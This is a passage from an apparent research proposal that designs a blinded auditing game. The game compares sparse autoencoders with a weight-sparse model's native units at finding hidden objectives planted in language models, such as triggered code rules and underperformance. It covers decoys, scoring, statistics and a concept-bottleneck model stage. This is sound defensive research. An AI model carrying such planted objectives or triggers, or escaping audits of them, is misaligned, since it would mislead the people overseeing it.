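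The contrast is less striking than it looks. A cosine similarity of 0.96 still allows a perpendicular change about 29% as large as the component along the original direction, and a small change can push a latent across its firing threshold. Applying random changes of the same size to the original activations would show how much of the drop comes from the SAE's sensitivity.

Other evidence suggests that many latents survive finetuning. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) found that finetuning Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics mainly shifted a small subset of latents in the layer it studied. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compared an SAE on Gemma 1 2B with one on its instruction-tuned version. After the researchers discarded about half of the latent pairs, the rest scored 0.84 on one similarity measure, where 1 is a perfect match, but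 only 0.25 on another that compares the relations between latents. Both studies looked at broad training on mathematics or instructions, and planting a narrow behaviour could have a smaller or more concentrated effect.

An SAE trained before the behaviour is planted tests whether a tool made for the original model can reveal something added later, while an SAE trained afterwards tests what the method can find in the finished model. The later SAE's training text should contain triggers only at their natural rate. Adding the planting data would make the SAE more likely to learn a latent for the behaviour, and a real auditor couldn't add it without already knowing the objective.

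Native units are always part of the finished model, but their written descriptions can be out of date. A fair comparison with an SAE trained before planting therefore uses native descriptions that were also written before planting.

| Timing | Dense arm | Native arm | Question tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before planting | old SAE and labels | current units, old labels | Do existing labels help after an update? |
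| After planting | new SAE and labels | current units, new labels | What can a full audit of the finished model find? |

The main game should use the second row, because it gives each route its best chance.

Auditors shouldn't have the original model in the main game, since many audits have no clean version for comparison. Szablewski and colleagues found that tools generally did better when they could compare a planted model with its original. In a weight-sparse model, subtracting the original weights from the planted model's would give a short list of changed connections, while in a dense model nearly every weight may have changed slightly. That could be an advantage of weight sparsity, so a separate arm should test it.

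### Auditors, time and scoring

Auditors without tools do not need to know which architecture they are testing. Auditors with tools will notice which it is, but organisers can still hide the objective, which models have one and what result the researchers expect. Taylor and colleagues separated the team that made the models from the team that audited them and appointed a referee to enforce the rules.

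Some models should be decoys with harmless habits, such as a preference for long variable names, because otherwise auditors could do better by calling every oddity an objective. In the first phase of Taylor and colleagues' game, the auditors wrongly flagged all three harmless models.

Auditors' prior experience gives the SAE an advantage, because human specialists have used SAEs for years and AI auditors have probably read far more about them than about weight-sparse circuits. Recruiting people who know neither method reduces this advantage, as does letting all auditors practise on models with known behaviours until their scores level off. The results should include those practice scores, because a remaining difference in skill could look like a difference between architectures.

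The tools also need equal development. Sheshadri and colleagues set aside 12 of their models for designing tools, and their SAE tool needed several rounds of filtering before an agent could use its output. A newly written display for native circuits would be at a disadvantage against a tool refined this way. Both development teams should get the same amount of time and the same practice models, and neither should see the models in the final game. Each team should also be free to display the kind of connection its tool finds, because a display limited to labels and example texts would hide the main benefit of weight sparsity.

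Time limits should start after this preparation. For AI auditors, the organisers can limit tokens. Sheshadri and colleagues ended each investigation after the agent had written 25,000 tokens, not counting tool output. A comparison of tools should limit tool output as well, or a tool that prints long reports will use more computation under the same limit. The results should also state how much compute was used to train the SAE and the native model.

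The organisers should publish the scoring rules before the first audit. Taylor and colleagues required auditors to assign at least 90% credence to each model that was underperforming and at most 50% to each harmless one, and to support this with evidence that the referee found sufficiently clear. For planted code rules, part of the scoring can be automatic. Auditors would state the trigger and the resulting behaviour, then predict the model's choice on 20 new prompts, half with the trigger and half near misses. An audit would succeed if at least 16 predictions were correct and a judge who didn't know which arm the audit came from accepted the description. Random guessing would get at least 16 right only about 0.6% of the time.

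### How many audits are needed

To compare success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ in two arms, the usual approximation for the number of independent audits per arm is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For success rates of 80% and 50%,

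$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.16 + 0.25)}{0.09} \approx 36.$$

A more cautious version of the test, with a correction for small samples, needs about 45.

This number is enough to test whether native units help compared with no tools. Comparing two uplifts takes more audits, because all four success rates are uncertain:

$$n = \frac{7.85 \sum_{a=1}^{4} p_a(1-p_a)}{D^2}.$$

If auditors succeed in 80% of audits with native units and 50% in each of the other arms, $D$ is 0.30 and each arm needs about 80 audits. If the SAE raises success to 60%, $D$ falls to 0.20 and each arm needs about 177. A game with 36 audits per arm could therefore be large enough to show that native units are useful but too small to show that they are more useful than an SAE.

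Audits that share a planted model are not independent either, since a model that is easy for one auditor is probably easy for the next. With $m$ audits per model and a correlation $r$ between their outcomes, the required number has to be multiplied by the design effect:

$$1 + (m-1)\,r.$$

At $r = 0.3$, four audits per model give a design effect of 1.9, so the number of audits needed rises from 36 to 69, spread over 18 models. With 16 audits per model, the design effect is 5.5, and the same comparison takes 198 audits on 13 models. More repetition therefore saves a few models but requires many more audits. The comparison always needs at least 11 models, because even unlimited audits of one model provide only as much information as $1/r$, or about 3.3, independent audits.

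The correlation can be high. In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment, the agent without extra tools identified a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but excessive deference to users in only 17 of 64. In a set split evenly between behaviours like these two, $r$ would be about 0.47. Copies of one behaviour trained from different seeds would be similarly hard to identify, so researchers need many different behaviours, not just many copies.

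Using the same planted models in the tool and no-tool arms recovers some of the lost precision, because a model's general difficulty cancels out when researchers calculate the uplift. A pilot can estimate how much the uplift still varies between models. Without that estimate, a cautious plan for $D = 0.30$ would multiply 80 by 1.9 to get 152 audits per arm, on 38 planted models of each architecture. AI agents could manage the total of 608 audits, but people would need 4,864 hours at eight hours per audit. People could instead repeat a small part of the game to check whether the agents' results hold for them.

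### A second stage in natural language

Goals that involve people or politics need a larger native model, such as Steerling-8B. Its dense partner should be a diffusion model without the concept module, because a standard model that writes from left to right would also differ in how auditors can prompt it. Guide Labs has trained pairs with and without the module at smaller sizes and reports that the module adds a small, constant amount to the loss, so the partner would need slightly less compute to reach the same loss.

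The main risk is that the hidden objective has no suitable concept slot. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) lists British spelling, typographic errors and broken Unicode among its examples of Steerling's unnamed concepts. These are surface features of text, and a hidden preference for one country's interests may not get a slot as easily.

Steerling's linear output layer makes it possible to measure where a planted behaviour ends up. If researchers keep that layer fixed, the change that planting causes in a token's score splits exactly into three parts:

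$$\Delta s = w \cdot \Delta \hat{k} + w \cdot \Delta \hat{u} + w \cdot \Delta \varepsilon.$$

Here $w$ is the token's vector in the output layer, $\hat{k}$ is the total contribution of the named concepts, $\hat{u}$ is that of the unnamed ones, and $\varepsilon$ is the residual. A large residual would mean that the objective bypasses the readable units. A small one wouldn't prove that the objective is readable, because the transformer layers before the concept module could compute the preference for a country, and the module would then show only ordinary concepts for trade or diplomacy.

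Before seeing any audit results, researchers should choose some objectives that closely match a named concept and others that match none. If the native units help only with the first kind, they are useful for checking suspicions that the concept list already covers, but not for finding an objective nobody anticipated.
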